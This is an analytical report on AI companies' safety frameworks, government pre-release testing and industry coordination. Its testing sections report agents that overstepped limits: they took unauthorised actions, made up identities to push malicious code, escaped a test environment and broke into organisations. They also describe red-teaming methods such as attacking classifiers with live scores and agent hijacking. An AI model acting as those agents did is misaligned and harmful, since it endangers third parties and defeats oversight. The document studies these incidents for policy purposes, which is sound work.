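Stelling, Murray and colleagues (2025) argue in *Evaluating AI Providers' Frontier Safety Frameworks* that a company should derive its capability thresholds from a *risk tolerance*, the greatest risk it will accept, stated as a probability and a severity. For example, a company might decide to accept no more than a one in 10,000 chance each year that its model contributes to an attack that kills 1,000 people. It would then work out which capabilities would push the risk above that level. A company that doesn't set a risk tolerance still accepts some risk, but outsiders can't see how much or notice when it rises.

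Developers can't measure the chance of an attack directly, so they rely on tests. Stelling and colleagues call the measurement a *key risk indicator*. OpenAI uses automated tests that it can repeat often, and follows them with slower investigations, such as trials with human experts, when the results justify it. Thresholds need a safety margin because both methods measure the risk only indirectly. A model that answers most virology questions correctly may still be little use to a novice in a laboratory, and a model that does badly may improve once somebody gives it better tools.

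When a model crosses the threshold, the company has to apply safeguards. Some protect the model from theft, while others, such as filters and monitoring, prevent customers from misusing it. For very capable models, a company may also need positive evidence of safety, often in the form of a *safety case*, a structured argument that the risk is acceptable. Such a case might rest on the model being unable to do harm, on controls that would stop it, or on evidence that it is unlikely to try. Stelling and colleagues want safeguards to have a measurable target too, which they call a *key control indicator*. A company could promise, for instance, that its filters will block 99.9 per cent of requests for help with a pathogen. An outsider could then check whether the model's test score has reached the threshold and, if it has, whether the filters meet their target.

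The decision rule specifies who judges whether the safeguards are good enough and what happens if they are not. At OpenAI, an internal Safety Advisory Group reviews the evidence and makes a recommendation, the company's leadership accepts or rejects it, and a committee of the board oversees the process. OpenAI also reserved the right to relax its requirements if a rival released a dangerous model without comparable safeguards, though it promised to acknowledge the change publicly. Several other companies also measure risk relative to competitors. Stelling and colleagues warn that this could lower standards across the industry, since each company could justify weaker safeguards by pointing to the others.

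The other parts of a framework mean little to outsiders unless the company tells them what happened. OpenAI, for example, promised to publish its reasons for a major deployment, but it could do so without saying whether its leaders had overruled the Safety Advisory Group.

### "Will" and "may"

Companies differ most in how firmly they commit to disclosing anything to outsiders. The table compares the frameworks that five of them had published by the end of 2025.

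| Company | What it "will" do | What it "may" or "aims to" do |
|---|---|---|
| Anthropic | Publish key information about tests and safeguards; notify a US government body if a model needs more than its baseline protections; commission an outside review of its compliance about once a year | Consult outside experts before its final decisions |
| OpenAI | Publish test results and its reasons for major deployments; use outside testers if it judges that a model warrants them and they are available | Redact or summarise what it publishes |
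| Google DeepMind | No firm promise to notify a government | Tell governments about a model that poses a serious risk it has not mitigated; tell other organisations |
| Meta | No firm promise to notify a government | Continue to share information through model cards and research papers |
| xAI | No firm promise of regular disclosure | Publish test results and information on whether it follows its framework; give governments or outside testers unredacted versions |

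The event that triggers a disclosure matters as much as the verb used to promise it. Suppose Anthropic and Google DeepMind each train a model that could help a novice make a biological weapon, and each builds safeguards it considers adequate. Anthropic would have to notify the US government, because it promised to do so if a model needed stronger protection. Google DeepMind would have no reason under its framework to notify anyone, because it aimed to do so only when a risk remained unmitigated. Yet the government might most want to hear about Google DeepMind's model, since it could disagree that the safeguards were adequate.

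A promise that a developer "will" do something can also be weak. OpenAI promised to use outside testers only if it thought the model warranted them and if suitable testers were available, so it could skip outside testing without breaking the promise if it never judged that a model warranted it. Anthropic's promise of an annual review had fewer conditions, but the review covered only whether the company had followed its own procedures, not whether they were good.

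A company with a weak disclosure clause may still disclose a good deal. xAI reserved almost complete discretion in its framework, but it has since signed a testing agreement with CAISI, as have Google and Microsoft. The written clauses indicate what outsiders can count on if a company's leaders change their minds or a result is embarrassing. Anthropic's 2025 text offered the most assurance of this kind, and xAI's probably offered the least.

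None of the five promised to warn other developers by a set deadline. The White House signatories among them had agreed to work towards sharing information with competitors, but their frameworks contained little procedure for doing so. Any such procedure is more likely to be in the Frontier Model Forum's private rules, which the public cannot use to hold a company to account.

### SaferAI's grades

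SaferAI, a non-profit that rates AI companies' risk management, carried out the most detailed comparison of the frameworks. In December 2025, Stelling and colleagues graded 12 companies against 65 weighted criteria. They scored each company on every criterion, and for each score they quoted the relevant text, explained their reasoning and suggested an improvement. A company that disagrees with its grade can therefore find the exact judgement it disputes.

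Anthropic scored highest, at 34 per cent, and Cohere lowest, at 8 per cent, with a median of 18 per cent. These low scores reflect a comparison with practice in industries such as aviation and nuclear power, which have had decades to develop theirs. The graders also calculated that a company would score 54 per cent, three times the median, if it adopted the best commitment that any of the 12 companies had made on each criterion. This is a fairer measure of what the companies could do now, since at least one of them has already put each of those commitments in writing.

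The criteria fall into four groups. The last column of the table gives the score a company would reach by copying its peers' best commitments.

| Area | Median score | Best of all peers combined |
|---|---|---|
| Finding risks | 16% | 47% |
| Analysing and evaluating risks | 17% | 39% |
| Treating risks | 21% | 54% |
| Governance | 20% | 75% |

Transparency belongs to the governance group, along with decision-making, internal challenge, audit, board oversight, and risk culture. This group has the widest gap between the median and the best combined score, at 55 percentage points. Stelling and colleagues suggest that companies can borrow good governance from other industries, whereas nobody yet knows how to do some of the technical analysis. If so, companies can't easily excuse low governance scores by saying they don't know how to do better. Banks have long had chief risk officers, but the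 median AI developer scored zero for having one. Anthropic scored 75 per cent on that criterion. Seven of the 12 companies scored zero for internal audit.

Every company scored below 25 per cent on risk tolerance. Most defined their limits with words such as "severe" or "acceptable", which a company can interpret as it likes when it wants to sell a model. Most also scored close to zero on looking for unknown risks, because their frameworks covered a fixed list of dangers, such as biological weapons and cyber attacks. This also limits disclosure, because the companies have no procedure for reporting dangers outside that list.

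The overall grades are at best a rough guide to openness. Most of the 65 criteria concern how a company manages risk, so a developer could share a great deal with governments and still get a poor grade. The graders checked whether companies had made each commitment, without judging its quality, and they acknowledge that companies may do more or less than they write down. They also used a benchmark that one of them, Siméon Campos, had helped to create, and another organisation might weight the criteria differently. These limitations do not undermine the main finding, which is that companies attached phrases such as "may consider" and "as appropriate" to their most important decisions, including whether to pause development, and often did not specify who would make the final decision. Stelling and colleagues conclude that the frameworks work better as internal tools than as a way for outsiders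 to hold companies to account.

Companies can also change their frameworks at any time. Some had weakened their commitments before SaferAI graded them, without a clear justification. A company may have good reason to drop a test that proved useless, but readers can't easily tell that from a weakened commitment unless the company publishes its changes and the reasons for them. Anthropic, which had the highest score, replaced its policy in February 2026 and removed its pledge to pause development, so its grade and its entry in the comparison above refer to a policy no longer in force.

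## What happens when a government gets a model before release?

A developer that gives a government early access to a model gets the testers' findings in return. Companies have strengthened their safeguards because of such findings, though the testers publish only part of what they learn.

### The agreement

In the US, early access usually starts with a memorandum of understanding, a document in which two parties record what they intend to do. OpenAI and Anthropic signed the first two in August 2024. According to NIST's *U.S. AI Safety Institute Signs Agreements Regarding AI Safety Research*, each company would give the US institute access to its major new models before and after public release. The institute would work closely with its British counterpart to suggest safety improvements. The memoranda are not legally binding (Jackson, 2024, *OpenAI and Anthropic Sign Deals With U.S. AI Safety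 Institute*), so the institute would have had no contract to enforce if either company had released a model without showing it to the institute first.

Google DeepMind, Microsoft and xAI signed agreements with CAISI in May 2026. By then, CAISI had renegotiated its two older agreements. NIST says the agreements support testing in classified environments. Testers there could, for example, ask a model about state secrets concerning nuclear weapons. NIST also says the agreements help the government understand AI capabilities and international competition. CAISI therefore tests models both to inform officials about the industry and to make products safer.

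According to slides from NIST (2026), the companies waive their terms of service so that testers can try to break a model's safeguards, and the centre shares its results with the companies in confidence. Confidentiality probably makes a company more willing to hand over a model with known faults, but it also makes it hard for anyone else to check whether the company fixed them.

### The version that testers receive

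Companies supply several versions of a model because each helps testers answer a different question. Anthropic's *Strengthening our safeguards through collaboration with US CAISI and UK AISI* (2025) describes giving both institutes versions ranging from a completely unprotected model to one with full safeguards. Testers could develop an attack on the unprotected model and then refine it against stronger defences. OpenAI's *Working with US CAISI and UK AISI* (2025) describes similar access for the UK institute.

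| What the company supplies | What testers can learn from it |
|---|---|
| A "helpful-only" model, which has fewer or no built-in refusals | How much dangerous help the model is capable of giving |
| A system with one safeguard switched off | Whether the other safeguards work without it |
| A prototype of a new safeguard | Which flaws the company should fix before customers use it |
| The full product | Whether an attack works from start to finish |

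The companies also shared information that would help an attacker. Anthropic gave testers the design of its safeguards, a record of known weaknesses, and live scores from its *classifiers*, programs that screen requests and answers for dangerous content. When an attack fails, a tester can see from the score how close it came and adjust the attack. OpenAI let UK AISI read the reasoning of the AI models that monitor for misuse, and switched off the system that bans suspicious accounts. Real attackers would have none of these advantages, as OpenAI notes, so a flaw that testers find this way may be much harder to exploit in practice.

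UK AISI's researchers receive no information about how companies train and create their leading models, according to *Inside the British lab hunting for dangers lurking in AI* (2026), a New York Times article in The Star. They can measure how a model behaves, but a good result would be less reassuring if the developer had trained the model on problems resembling their tests, and they would struggle to tell whether it had.

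Testing a model with weakened safeguards is also dangerous in itself. eWEEK's *UK Weighs Statutory AI Pre-Deployment Testing Amid Agent Security Incidents* (2026) describes cyber tests that UK AISI ran in July 2026 on agents using Anthropic's Mythos 5 and OpenAI's GPT-5.6 Sol. The institute had given the agents internet access and switched off the companies' cyber classifiers to measure the models' full abilities. In 10 of 122 runs, agents took a total of 19 unauthorised actions. In the most serious case, an agent invented online identities and tried to persuade a maintainer of a real open-source project to accept malicious code. The attempt failed, and UK AISI found no real-world harm. But an institute that asks for dangerous models needs to contain them at least as well as their developers do, and UK AISI did not contain the agents well enough in those runs.

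### Who tests, and for what

CAISI tests models for cyber, chemical and biological dangers, and measures their general ability in software engineering, reasoning and mathematics. It also studies *agent hijacking*, in which an attacker hides instructions in something an AI agent will read, such as an email, so that the agent obeys the attacker instead of the user. To test this, its staff built a replica of an office software suite and used AI to fill it with thousands of realistic files.

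A small centre cannot employ experts in all these fields, so CAISI chairs the Testing Risks of AI for National Security (TRAINS) taskforce, through which other agencies lend specialists and equipment. NIST's *U.S. AI Safety Institute Establishes New U.S. Government Taskforce* lists the founding members in November 2024 as the Departments of Defense, Energy and Homeland Security and the National Institutes of Health, with ten national laboratories taking part through the Energy Department. By May 2026, more than ten agencies were taking part. The taskforce also covers nuclear security, critical infrastructure and conventional military capabilities.

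To test whether a model could help a novice grow a dangerous virus, CAISI's own staff can run the model and collect its answers, while a biologist from another agency judges whether a novice could follow them. CAISI can also use private test questions through its agreements with outside research bodies. Published questions may have been in the model's training data, so a high score on them might reflect memory more than skill.

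Involving so many agencies may have a drawback for the developer. NIST says one of the taskforce's goals is to pass findings to the national security community for its own use. The National Security Agency (NSA), a member of the taskforce, both collects foreign intelligence and protects government networks. It might see uses the developer would not welcome for a model with strong hacking skills. A developer would therefore want clear limits on use, as well as a promise to protect its trade secrets.

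UK AISI has about 100 staff, recruited from the intelligence agencies, universities and technology companies. They study cyber attacks, chemical and biological weapons, how AI can manipulate people, and whether models behave differently when they recognise a test.

### How long it takes, and what comes out

Neither of NIST's announcements about the agreements mentions a minimum testing period. Testers can find a flaw quickly. UK AISI's *red team*, a group that attacks systems to find their weaknesses, got hacking tips out of OpenAI's newest chatbot in about six hours, according to The Star. Fixing a system takes longer. OpenAI and UK AISI worked on safeguards against biological misuse from May 2025 until the release of GPT-5 that August, and their teams met about once a week. The institute attacked a prototype, OpenAI strengthened it, and the institute attacked it again.

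The developer learns much more than the public does. techUK (2024), a British trade association, reported that UK AISI would keep the details of its methods confidential to prevent manipulation. The institute would publish selected results as early warnings of possible harm, subject to restrictions on proprietary and sensitive information.

The institute can publish quickly. It was the only government body outside the US to test Anthropic's Mythos, and it released its findings six days after Anthropic announced the model in April 2026. CAISI has been less open about American models. The two reports on particular models that NIST listed in its March 2026 slides were both about models from DeepSeek, a Chinese developer.

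### Flaws that companies fixed

The clearest case of pre-release government testing leading to fixes involves Anthropic's Claude Opus 4 and 4.1. Before the company deployed the models, both institutes tested several early versions of its Constitutional Classifiers, which detect attempts to get around a model's safeguards. The testers found several ways to disguise harmful requests so that the classifiers missed them. One method was so effective that Anthropic restructured its safeguards to fix the underlying weakness, rather than block only that attack. The company doesn't date each discovery and says some came after deployment, so the restructuring may have come after both releases.

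OpenAI's work with UK AISI covered GPT-5 and ChatGPT Agent, a product that can operate a computer for its user. The institute sent OpenAI more than a dozen detailed vulnerability reports. OpenAI changed the product, corrected how it enforced its policies, and trained some of its classifiers further. It also fixed settings that had let dangerous material through without triggering a check. OpenAI says that towards the end of the work, testers needed sophisticated techniques to defeat all the safeguards, and set off so many warnings that the company would probably have banned real attackers before they succeeded. OpenAI released ChatGPT Agent in July, during this work, so some of the fixes probably came after the launch.

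CAISI found two more flaws in ChatGPT Agent, which a skilled attacker could have used to take over the computer systems the agent was using. The team at first thought the flaws were harmless, but then found it could exploit them by combining them with agent hijacking. The combined attack worked about half the time. OpenAI fixed the flaws within one business day of hearing about them. CAISI's attacks were on the released product. Early access had helped the team understand how the system worked, and testing after release gave it time to turn that knowledge into an attack.

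These accounts come mostly from the companies, which had good reason to report successes. NIST's *CAISI Works with OpenAI and Anthropic to Promote Secure AI Innovation* (2025) confirms that the testing led to concrete security improvements, but refers readers to the companies' posts for the details. Outsiders don't know how many of the reported flaws remain unfixed. UK AISI has found major safety gaps in every leading model it has tested, so the repairs have made attacks harder without making any model secure. There is fairly good evidence that government testing improves safeguards, but neither company describes delaying a release because of what the testers found, so these cases don't show that testing has kept a dangerous model off the market.

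### What did companies promise at Bletchley?

Government testers can only find flaws in models that companies give them, and in 2024 critics questioned whether companies were keeping a promise to provide them. Morrison reported the earliest version of that promise in June 2023, in *Rishi Sunak touts UK AI safety research at London Tech Week*. Sunak, then the UK's prime minister, announced that Anthropic, Google DeepMind and OpenAI would give British researchers early access to new models. At the Bletchley summit that November, he claimed that governments and companies had reached a broader agreement to work together on testing new models before release.

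The written record is vaguer. The UK government's *Safety Testing* (2023) lists ten businesses at the session, counting Google and Google DeepMind separately, and refers to the importance of bringing governments and developers together. In its press release, the government said participants had agreed that governments have a role in ensuring external testing happens. A company could agree to this without promising to hand over its next model. If any company made a more specific commitment, neither it nor the government published the terms.

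In April 2024, Politico reported that several leading companies had not given the UK's AI Security Institute access to their new models before release. The institute's own statements that year were more positive but modest. In February, it said it had begun testing models before deployment, and later in the year it mentioned tests on one such model and "real engagement" from the leading companies.

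Both sides could be right. If the companies had promised access to every major model, one test in the first few months suggests that most broke that promise. If they had only agreed to work towards testing, they were slow but broke no promise. The government deserves part of the blame, because it announced an agreement without publishing terms that anyone could check.

Access improved unevenly after that. Google DeepMind released Gemini 2.5 Pro in March 2025 without first giving it to the UK institute, according to *60 U.K. Lawmakers Accuse Google of Breaking AI Safety Pledge*, although a spokesperson said the company had shared the model with the institute. In July 2026, the UK's AI minister, Kanishka Narayan, told Parliament that the institute was getting recent core models from Google DeepMind, Anthropic and OpenAI before deployment, according to eWEEK. Sunak had named the same three companies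 in June 2023. Meta, Microsoft, Mistral and xAI also attended the Bletchley session, but eWEEK's account of Narayan's evidence doesn't mention them.

### The order of June 2026

President Trump's order of 2 June 2026 describes a common early access scheme for models with advanced hacking abilities. The White House had abruptly postponed a nearly identical draft in late May, according to Lennett's *Trump Signs Previously Shelved AI Executive Order* (2026). *Artificial Intelligence Innovation and Security Executive Order* (2026), an analysis by the lobbying firm BGR, reports that the draft would have allowed testers up to 90 days of access, which some industry officials wanted to cut to 14. The signed order allows up to 30.

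The order gave officials 60 days to develop the classified benchmark and choose the threshold for a covered frontier model. Before deciding whether a model qualifies, the NSA's director must consult other officials, including the National Cyber Director and the president's science adviser.

Secrecy stops hostile governments from studying the tests and makes it harder for developers to train a model to score just below the threshold. But it also prevents outside researchers from judging whether the threshold is sensible. Officials may share their assessments with developers and researchers where they think it appropriate, so a company might learn that its model had qualified without learning exactly why.

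The terms of access must address insider risk, such as a government employee stealing the model, as well as cybersecurity and trade secrets.

The developer and the government together choose the trusted partners, whose role is to help defend important systems. If a model is unusually good at finding flaws in the software that hospitals and banks use, the partners can use it to find and fix those flaws before attackers have a similar tool. The order separately creates a clearinghouse to coordinate finding flaws and distributing fixes. Early access could also give a partner an advantage over its competitors, so helping to choose partners gives the government some commercial influence. The order lists secure innovation and stronger critical infrastructure as the aims of the choice, but sets no detailed criteria.

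In the White House text, the 30 days come before a model's release "to other trusted partners", not before its public release. The word "other" implies that the government is a trusted partner and gets the model before the rest. Some summaries get this timing wrong, including SiliconANGLE's *White House invites AI companies to review its new AI safety framework* (2026), which repeats earlier reports that Trump wanted companies to submit models 30 days before public release.

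The difference matters for a model like Mythos, which Anthropic announced without releasing it to the public. If the 30 days ended at public release, private partners could receive such a model before the government did, and the government might never receive it. The text also sets a maximum of 30 days but no minimum, so a developer could offer two days and still be within the wording.

The order bars mandatory licensing, but another section preserves the powers agencies already have by law, including export controls.

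The scheme is much narrower than CAISI's agreements because the benchmark measures only cyber capabilities. A model that could help someone make a biological weapon but was poor at hacking would not qualify. CAISI's role is unclear. The order doesn't name the centre, and assigns the Treasury, the NSA and the Cybersecurity and Infrastructure Security Agency to design the scheme. They must consult the Commerce Department through the director of NIST, CAISI's parent body. A developer could end up giving the same model to CAISI under one agreement and to the security agencies under another, with different rules for each.

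### The August framework

The 60 days ended on 1 August. On 4 August, Stanciuc (2026) reported in *US finalises voluntary tests for AI models' hacking powers* that a White House official said the framework had met its deadline and talks on next steps were under way. But SiliconANGLE had reported on 3 August that companies including Anthropic, OpenAI, Google and Meta were about to review a draft with the Office of the National Cyber Director. Most likely, the agencies had finished their own version but had not settled the details with developers.

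As of 3 August, the White House had not published details of how companies would submit models, how officials would test them, or what would happen after a worrying result. It is also unclear which companies have joined, if any. No public list of participants appears to exist, and an invitation to review a draft does not commit a company to taking part. The five developers with CAISI agreements seem the most likely to participate because they already give the government access to their models.

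### Advice without a veto

Sunak told the New York Times that companies "can't be left to mark their own homework". Early access lets a government test a model, but the company still decides whether to release it. Suppose testers get a model 30 days before its release to partners, and find on day 25 that it can break into banks' networks and that its safeguards don't prevent this. They can tell the company and warn other agencies, but the company can still release the model on schedule if it disagrees or would rather fix the problem later. The testers themselves have no power over the release. The White House has other ways to influence a release, and SiliconANGLE reports that it told OpenAI to stagger the launch of GPT-5.6.

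A tester without legal powers also needs the company to invite it back. It might lose access to the next model if it publishes a harsh report on this one, so it has a reason to soften its public findings. UK AISI's quick publication on Mythos suggests that testers can withstand this pressure, though Anthropic was itself warning people about that model's abilities and was unlikely to object to the findings. A better test would be publishing a report that a developer's safeguards had failed while the developer was advertising them.

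Thirty days may be long enough to measure a dangerous ability, but it is short for repairing safeguards. OpenAI and UK AISI met about once a week for roughly three months, and at that pace 30 days would allow about four meetings. Anthropic and OpenAI both say that continuing work with the institutes is more valuable than one-off evaluations, because testers who know a system well can find more complex flaws. A developer can start earlier under its agreement with CAISI, and probably should if it wants useful advice, but the developers with the most to hide are the least likely to do so.

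### CAISI's money and independence

CAISI's budget is small for the work it has to do. Its $10 million a year is about one-eighth of its British counterpart's annual budget, according to the AP report carried by ABC News. Some comparisons exaggerate the gap by setting that $10 million against the £360 million of government money behind UK AISI, which must cover several years. UK AISI pays staff below its senior leaders up to £145,000, or about $195,000. At that salary, CAISI's whole budget would pay for about 50 people and leave nothing for computing. Other agencies contribute staff and equipment through TRAINS, so the US government can bring more to a test than CAISI's budget suggests, but CAISI still has to organise the work and deal with the companies.

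The federal testing centre has lacked stable leadership. In April 2026, the government hired a director and fired him within days, and his replacement resigned after a few months. The head of NIST is now also the centre's acting director. OpenAI has urged policymakers to give the centre more money and support. The company may sincerely want better testing, but it might also prefer a strong federal tester to differing demands from the states.

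In August, Congress began asking why CAISI had stopped publishing its reports. The halt may have been recent, because the AI Security Institute listed a joint assessment with CAISI among its posts that July. The assessment found that Kimi K3, a Chinese model, trailed the leading closed American models in cyber capabilities. CAISI can still give developers private feedback, so the halt doesn't necessarily make their models less safe. But outsiders can't tell what CAISI found if it doesn't publish a report, just as they can't tell what a developer found if a system card omits a result.

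This makes the AP's November report more troubling. It said that CAISI's officials had been asked to report informally to a White House office. Critics of the request worry that the administration could alter or mute findings to please the technology industry. The AP's two sources for the request spoke anonymously, and the White House did not answer its specific questions about the centre. The AP does not describe any finding that the White House changed.

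Others argue that closer contact with Trump could bring CAISI more prominence and perhaps more money. The argument has some force, because a small office inside NIST has little influence in Washington, whereas a warning that reaches the president's staff could lead to action the testers cannot take themselves. But the same access would make it easier to suppress an inconvenient result, and few people outside government would notice as long as CAISI publishes nothing. A bigger budget would help the centre test more models but would not remove that risk. Publishing regularly, on a schedule the White House could not change, would do more to reduce it.

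## What coordination does disclosure produce?

Disclosure produces coordination when developers change what they do because of what they learn about one another. The weakest form is a shared vocabulary, where developers describe risk in the same terms. Developers can also share thresholds and tests, which means they agree on how much capability is too much and how to measure it. They can respond jointly to a threat that has already appeared, such as a new way to defeat safeguards. The strongest form is mutual restraint, where each developer gives up something valuable, such as an early release, because the others do too. There is good evidence of a shared vocabulary, some evidence of joint responses, and very little evidence of shared thresholds or mutual restraint.

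### Twelve frameworks with one outline

METR's *Common Elements of Frontier AI Safety Policies* (2025) provides the fullest evidence of a shared vocabulary. METR, a non-profit that evaluates AI models, looked for nine elements in the safety frameworks of 12 developers.

| Element | Frameworks that include it |
|---|---|
| Safeguards on deployment | 12 |
| Oversight and accountability | 12 |
| A process for updating the framework | 12 |
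| Protection of model weights from theft | 11 |
| Capability thresholds | 9 |
| Conditions for halting deployment | 9 |
| Timing of tests | 9 |
| Conditions for halting development | 8 |
| Tests that draw out a model's full abilities | 7 |

The companies agree least on the elements that could stop a model or make it look more dangerous. All 12 address accountability, which can be as simple as describing internal committees, but four give no conditions for halting development.

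The plans also cover different risks. Most cover biological weapons and cyber attacks, and many cover AI that automates AI research. Meta left out automated research. Google DeepMind added harmful manipulation and *misalignment*, meaning a model that pursues goals its developers did not intend. Cohere concentrated on more ordinary harms, such as malware and discriminatory outputs.

Twelve companies working from the same instructions would produce similar frameworks even if none had read another's, so the common outline may or may not have come from companies copying what others disclosed. METR proposed this kind of policy in 2023, and the first company tried one that September. METR's original comparison, in August 2024, covered only three policies. Most of the others followed the Seoul summit, where companies had promised to publish frameworks with thresholds and safeguards.

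If companies had studied their rivals' frameworks closely, the best commitments should have spread. But Stelling and colleagues found that a company adopting the best of its peers' commitments would score three times the median, so most of those commitments had not spread. This suggests that common origins explain more of the frameworks' shared outline than disclosure does. Publication still made this comparison possible, and a company can now see which commitments its rivals have made that it has not.

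### Different thresholds, and one exchange of tests

Frameworks that use similar terms can set different standards. In the frameworks that METR compared, Anthropic counted a person with an undergraduate science degree as having a "basic technical background", while Microsoft counted someone with similar education as medium-skilled. Microsoft rated a model that greatly lowers the barriers for low-skilled people "Critical", while a similar model would reach only "High" under OpenAI's framework.

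The companies also chose different baselines for measuring how much a model helps. OpenAI used the tools available in 2021, and Google DeepMind used a world without generative AI. Two developers could therefore test the same model, get the same answers and announce different risk levels. A government that read both announcements could easily conclude that one developer's model was more dangerous than the other's.

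Developers have come closer to sharing tests than to sharing thresholds. In the summer of 2025, OpenAI and Anthropic each ran its own safety tests on the other's publicly released models. OpenAI, which published its findings on 27 August, tested whether Claude models follow the right instructions when several conflict, whether users can persuade them to bypass their safeguards, how often they invent facts, and whether they scheme against their users. Anthropic tested OpenAI's models for flattery, support for dangerous actions, self-preservation and the ability to get around safety checks.

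OpenAI and Anthropic found strengths and weaknesses in each other's models, according to Mezha's *OpenAI та Anthropic провели взаємну оцінку безпеки своїх моделей ШІ*, a Ukrainian article relaying Engadget's report. Claude models handled conflicting instructions well and often declined to answer when they might be wrong. Anthropic found that OpenAI's o3 and o4-mini behaved much like its own models, but it was worried about GPT-4o and GPT-4.1. Every model Anthropic tested except o3 flattered users to some degree.

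It is harder to find anything that changed as a result of the tests. OpenAI pointed out that GPT-5, launched after the tests, was much less prone to flattery and invented facts and much more resistant to misuse. But the launch came so soon after the tests that OpenAI had probably already done most of the work on the model. Anthropic's tests did not include GPT-5, and since both companies tested only released models, neither could warn the other before a launch.

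The exchange showed that rivals can test each other's models and publish unflattering results, even during a dispute. Mezha reports that earlier that August, Anthropic had cut OpenAI off from its tools over a possible breach of its terms of use. The exchange was a pilot between two companies, whereas nuclear operators regularly review one another's plants.

Google, OpenAI and Anthropic plan to set up their own standards body, without government oversight, by the end of 2026 or early in 2027, according to The Information's *Google, OpenAI and Anthropic AI Safety Group Takes Shape*. Common standards would make safety test results easier to compare, though not necessarily more informative. Alex Mallen of Redwood Research, a non-profit that studies the loss of human control over AI, told NPR in *This is how evaluators test if an AI model is safe* (2026) that test results may reveal little about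 how a model behaves in other settings. The three companies would also have an incentive to choose standards they can all meet.

### Warnings between rivals

The main arrangement for joint responses is an agreement that every member of the Frontier Model Forum signed in March 2025. The six members are Amazon, Anthropic, Google, Meta, Microsoft and OpenAI. Frontier Model Forum's *FMF Announces First-Of-Its-Kind Information-Sharing Agreement* describes three categories of information that members can exchange:

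- flaws in models, such as a *jailbreak*, a prompt that defeats a model's safeguards;
- threats from outsiders who try to break into models or manipulate them, including who they are and how they work;
- dangerous capabilities, such as skill at hacking or at acting without supervision.

The agreement lets members share information but does not oblige them to, so a company could sign it and never send a warning. Any information members share stays confidential. In a May 2026 brief, the Frontier Model Forum lists nine permitted uses of the information, all related to safety or security. For example, a company that learns that a rival's model is unusually good at hacking could design a test for the same ability, but could not use the information to plan a competing product. Such misuse would be hard to detect because product plans and safety plans often draw on the same facts.

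There is little public information about how members have used the agreement. Before the agreement, the Forum had alerted researchers at other member companies to jailbreaks that Anthropic was publishing and to OpenAI's reports on malicious users. In February 2026, the Forum's *FMF Information-Sharing of Frontier AI Threats and Vulnerabilities* reported that members had exchanged collections of jailbreaks, safety protocols and information about vulnerabilities. The Forum had also used the channel to develop guidance and test data for questions that could come from either a scientist or an attacker. In May, the Forum claimed that the exchanges had improved security at member companies.

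But the Frontier Model Forum's statements give no count of warnings and describe no flaw that a member fixed because of one. *The Frontier Model Forum exists in part to solve exactly this problem*, a comment on an online forum, points out that the full text of the agreement is not public either, so outsiders cannot tell how the Forum would enforce it. Some secrecy is sensible, but publishing a yearly count of warnings and how long members took to act on them would help attackers very little.

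Developers outside the Frontier Model Forum, such as xAI and Mistral, do not get the warnings. The Forum planned in February to try sharing with other frontier companies. It also wants to keep its channel separate from legal reporting, and argues that companies will tell one another less if warning a rival can trigger a duty to report to a regulator. That seems right, but keeping the channel separate also means that regulators may not hear about some serious problems.

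The clearest joint response on record is to *distillation*, in which a developer trains a new model on the answers of a stronger one. According to *Frontier Model Forum*, an online article that relays Bloomberg's reporting, OpenAI, Anthropic and Google announced in April 2026 that they were sharing methods of detecting Chinese companies that distill their models without permission. In *Testimony of Chris Meserole*, Meserole (2026), the Forum's director, told Congress that the copy acquires the original's abilities without its safeguards. Distillation is therefore a safety problem, but it also costs the three companies money, so their cooperation is weaker evidence that they would act together against a danger that threatens only the public.

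In July 2026, OpenAI's models escaped from a test environment and attacked Hugging Face, a site where developers store and share code. Anthropic later discovered that its models had broken into three organisations during tests. OpenAI's disclosure may have prompted Anthropic to look, but The Korea Times' *Top tech companies urge global response against AI cyber threats* (2026) gives only the order of events. In August, both companies joined more than 100 organisations in an open letter calling for a collective response to AI cyber attacks. The signatories asked AI developers to provide money, training and access to models, but did not specify amounts.

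A more practical proposal came from an alliance of over 120 organisations that Nvidia brought together. Infosecurity Magazine's *NVIDIA Group Proposes SAFE Initiative for Agentic Threat Intel Sharing* describes a confidential exchange for reports of AI incidents and near misses, governed independently so that no single company could control it. Near misses matter because when an agent tests a boundary and fails, there is no victim to make the event public. The exchange was still a draft when the alliance announced it, but the proposal suggests that many companies did not think the Forum's channel met their needs.

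### When does holding back pay?

Companies give up little by exchanging warnings. They give up more by showing restraint, and whether that is worthwhile depends on what each company expects the other to do. Suppose two developers each have a model that needs several more weeks of safety work. Each must decide whether to hold its model back or rush it out, without knowing what the other will do. The table shows what one developer gets, counting profit, reputation and the risk of an accident.

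| | The other holds back | The other rushes |
|---|---|---|
| It holds back | 4 | 0 |
| It rushes | 3 | 2 |

Both developers do best if both hold back. But a developer that holds back alone loses its customers without making the world safer, so it will hold back only if it is fairly confident that its rival will too. Let *p* be the probability that the rival holds back. Holding back is worth 4*p* on average, and rushing is worth 3*p* + 2(1 − *p*), or 2 + *p*, so holding back is better only when *p* is above 2/3.

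Disclosure can change a developer's decision by changing *p*, the probability that its rival holds back. When *p* is 50 per cent, rushing has an expected payoff of 2.5 and holding back has only 2. If the rival publishes a convincing plan to hold back and *p* rises to 80 per cent, the expected payoff is 3.2 for holding back and 2.8 for rushing.

The plan has to be convincing, but even a developer that intends to rush has a reason to publish one, because it gets 3 if its rival waits and only 2 if its rival rushes. Suppose a developer at first thinks its rival equally likely to wait or rush. It knows that a rival planning to wait would certainly publish a promise to do so, and that one planning to rush would publish the same promise with probability *q*. Seeing the promise then raises *p* from 1/2 to 1/(1 + *q*), which is above 2/3 only if *q* is below 1/2. A promise therefore persuades only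 if a rival planning to rush would probably not make it. Outside checks help by making a false promise more likely to be discovered.

If rushing alone is worth 5 instead of 3, perhaps because the first company to release wins most of the customers, then rushing is worth 2 + 3*p*, which is more than 4*p* for any probability *p*. A developer would rush even if it were certain that its rival would wait, so disclosure alone would not change its decision. Economists call this game a *prisoner's dilemma*, and the version where rushing alone is worth 3 an *assurance game*.

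A penalty can turn the prisoner's dilemma back into an assurance game. If a developer is fined more than 1 for rushing, rushing alone is worth less than 4, so a developer confident that its rival will wait would rather wait too. If the fine is more than 2, it would wait whatever its rival did.

Repeated rounds can also help developers coordinate. A developer that rushes gains 1 today, but if its rival responds by rushing from then on, it loses 2 in every later round. Waiting is worthwhile if the chance of another round is always at least one in three. Disclosure matters because each developer has to find out whether the other kept its word in the last round. Repetition doesn't help if the first developer to rush gains a permanent lead, because there are then no later rounds.

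### Which game are developers in?

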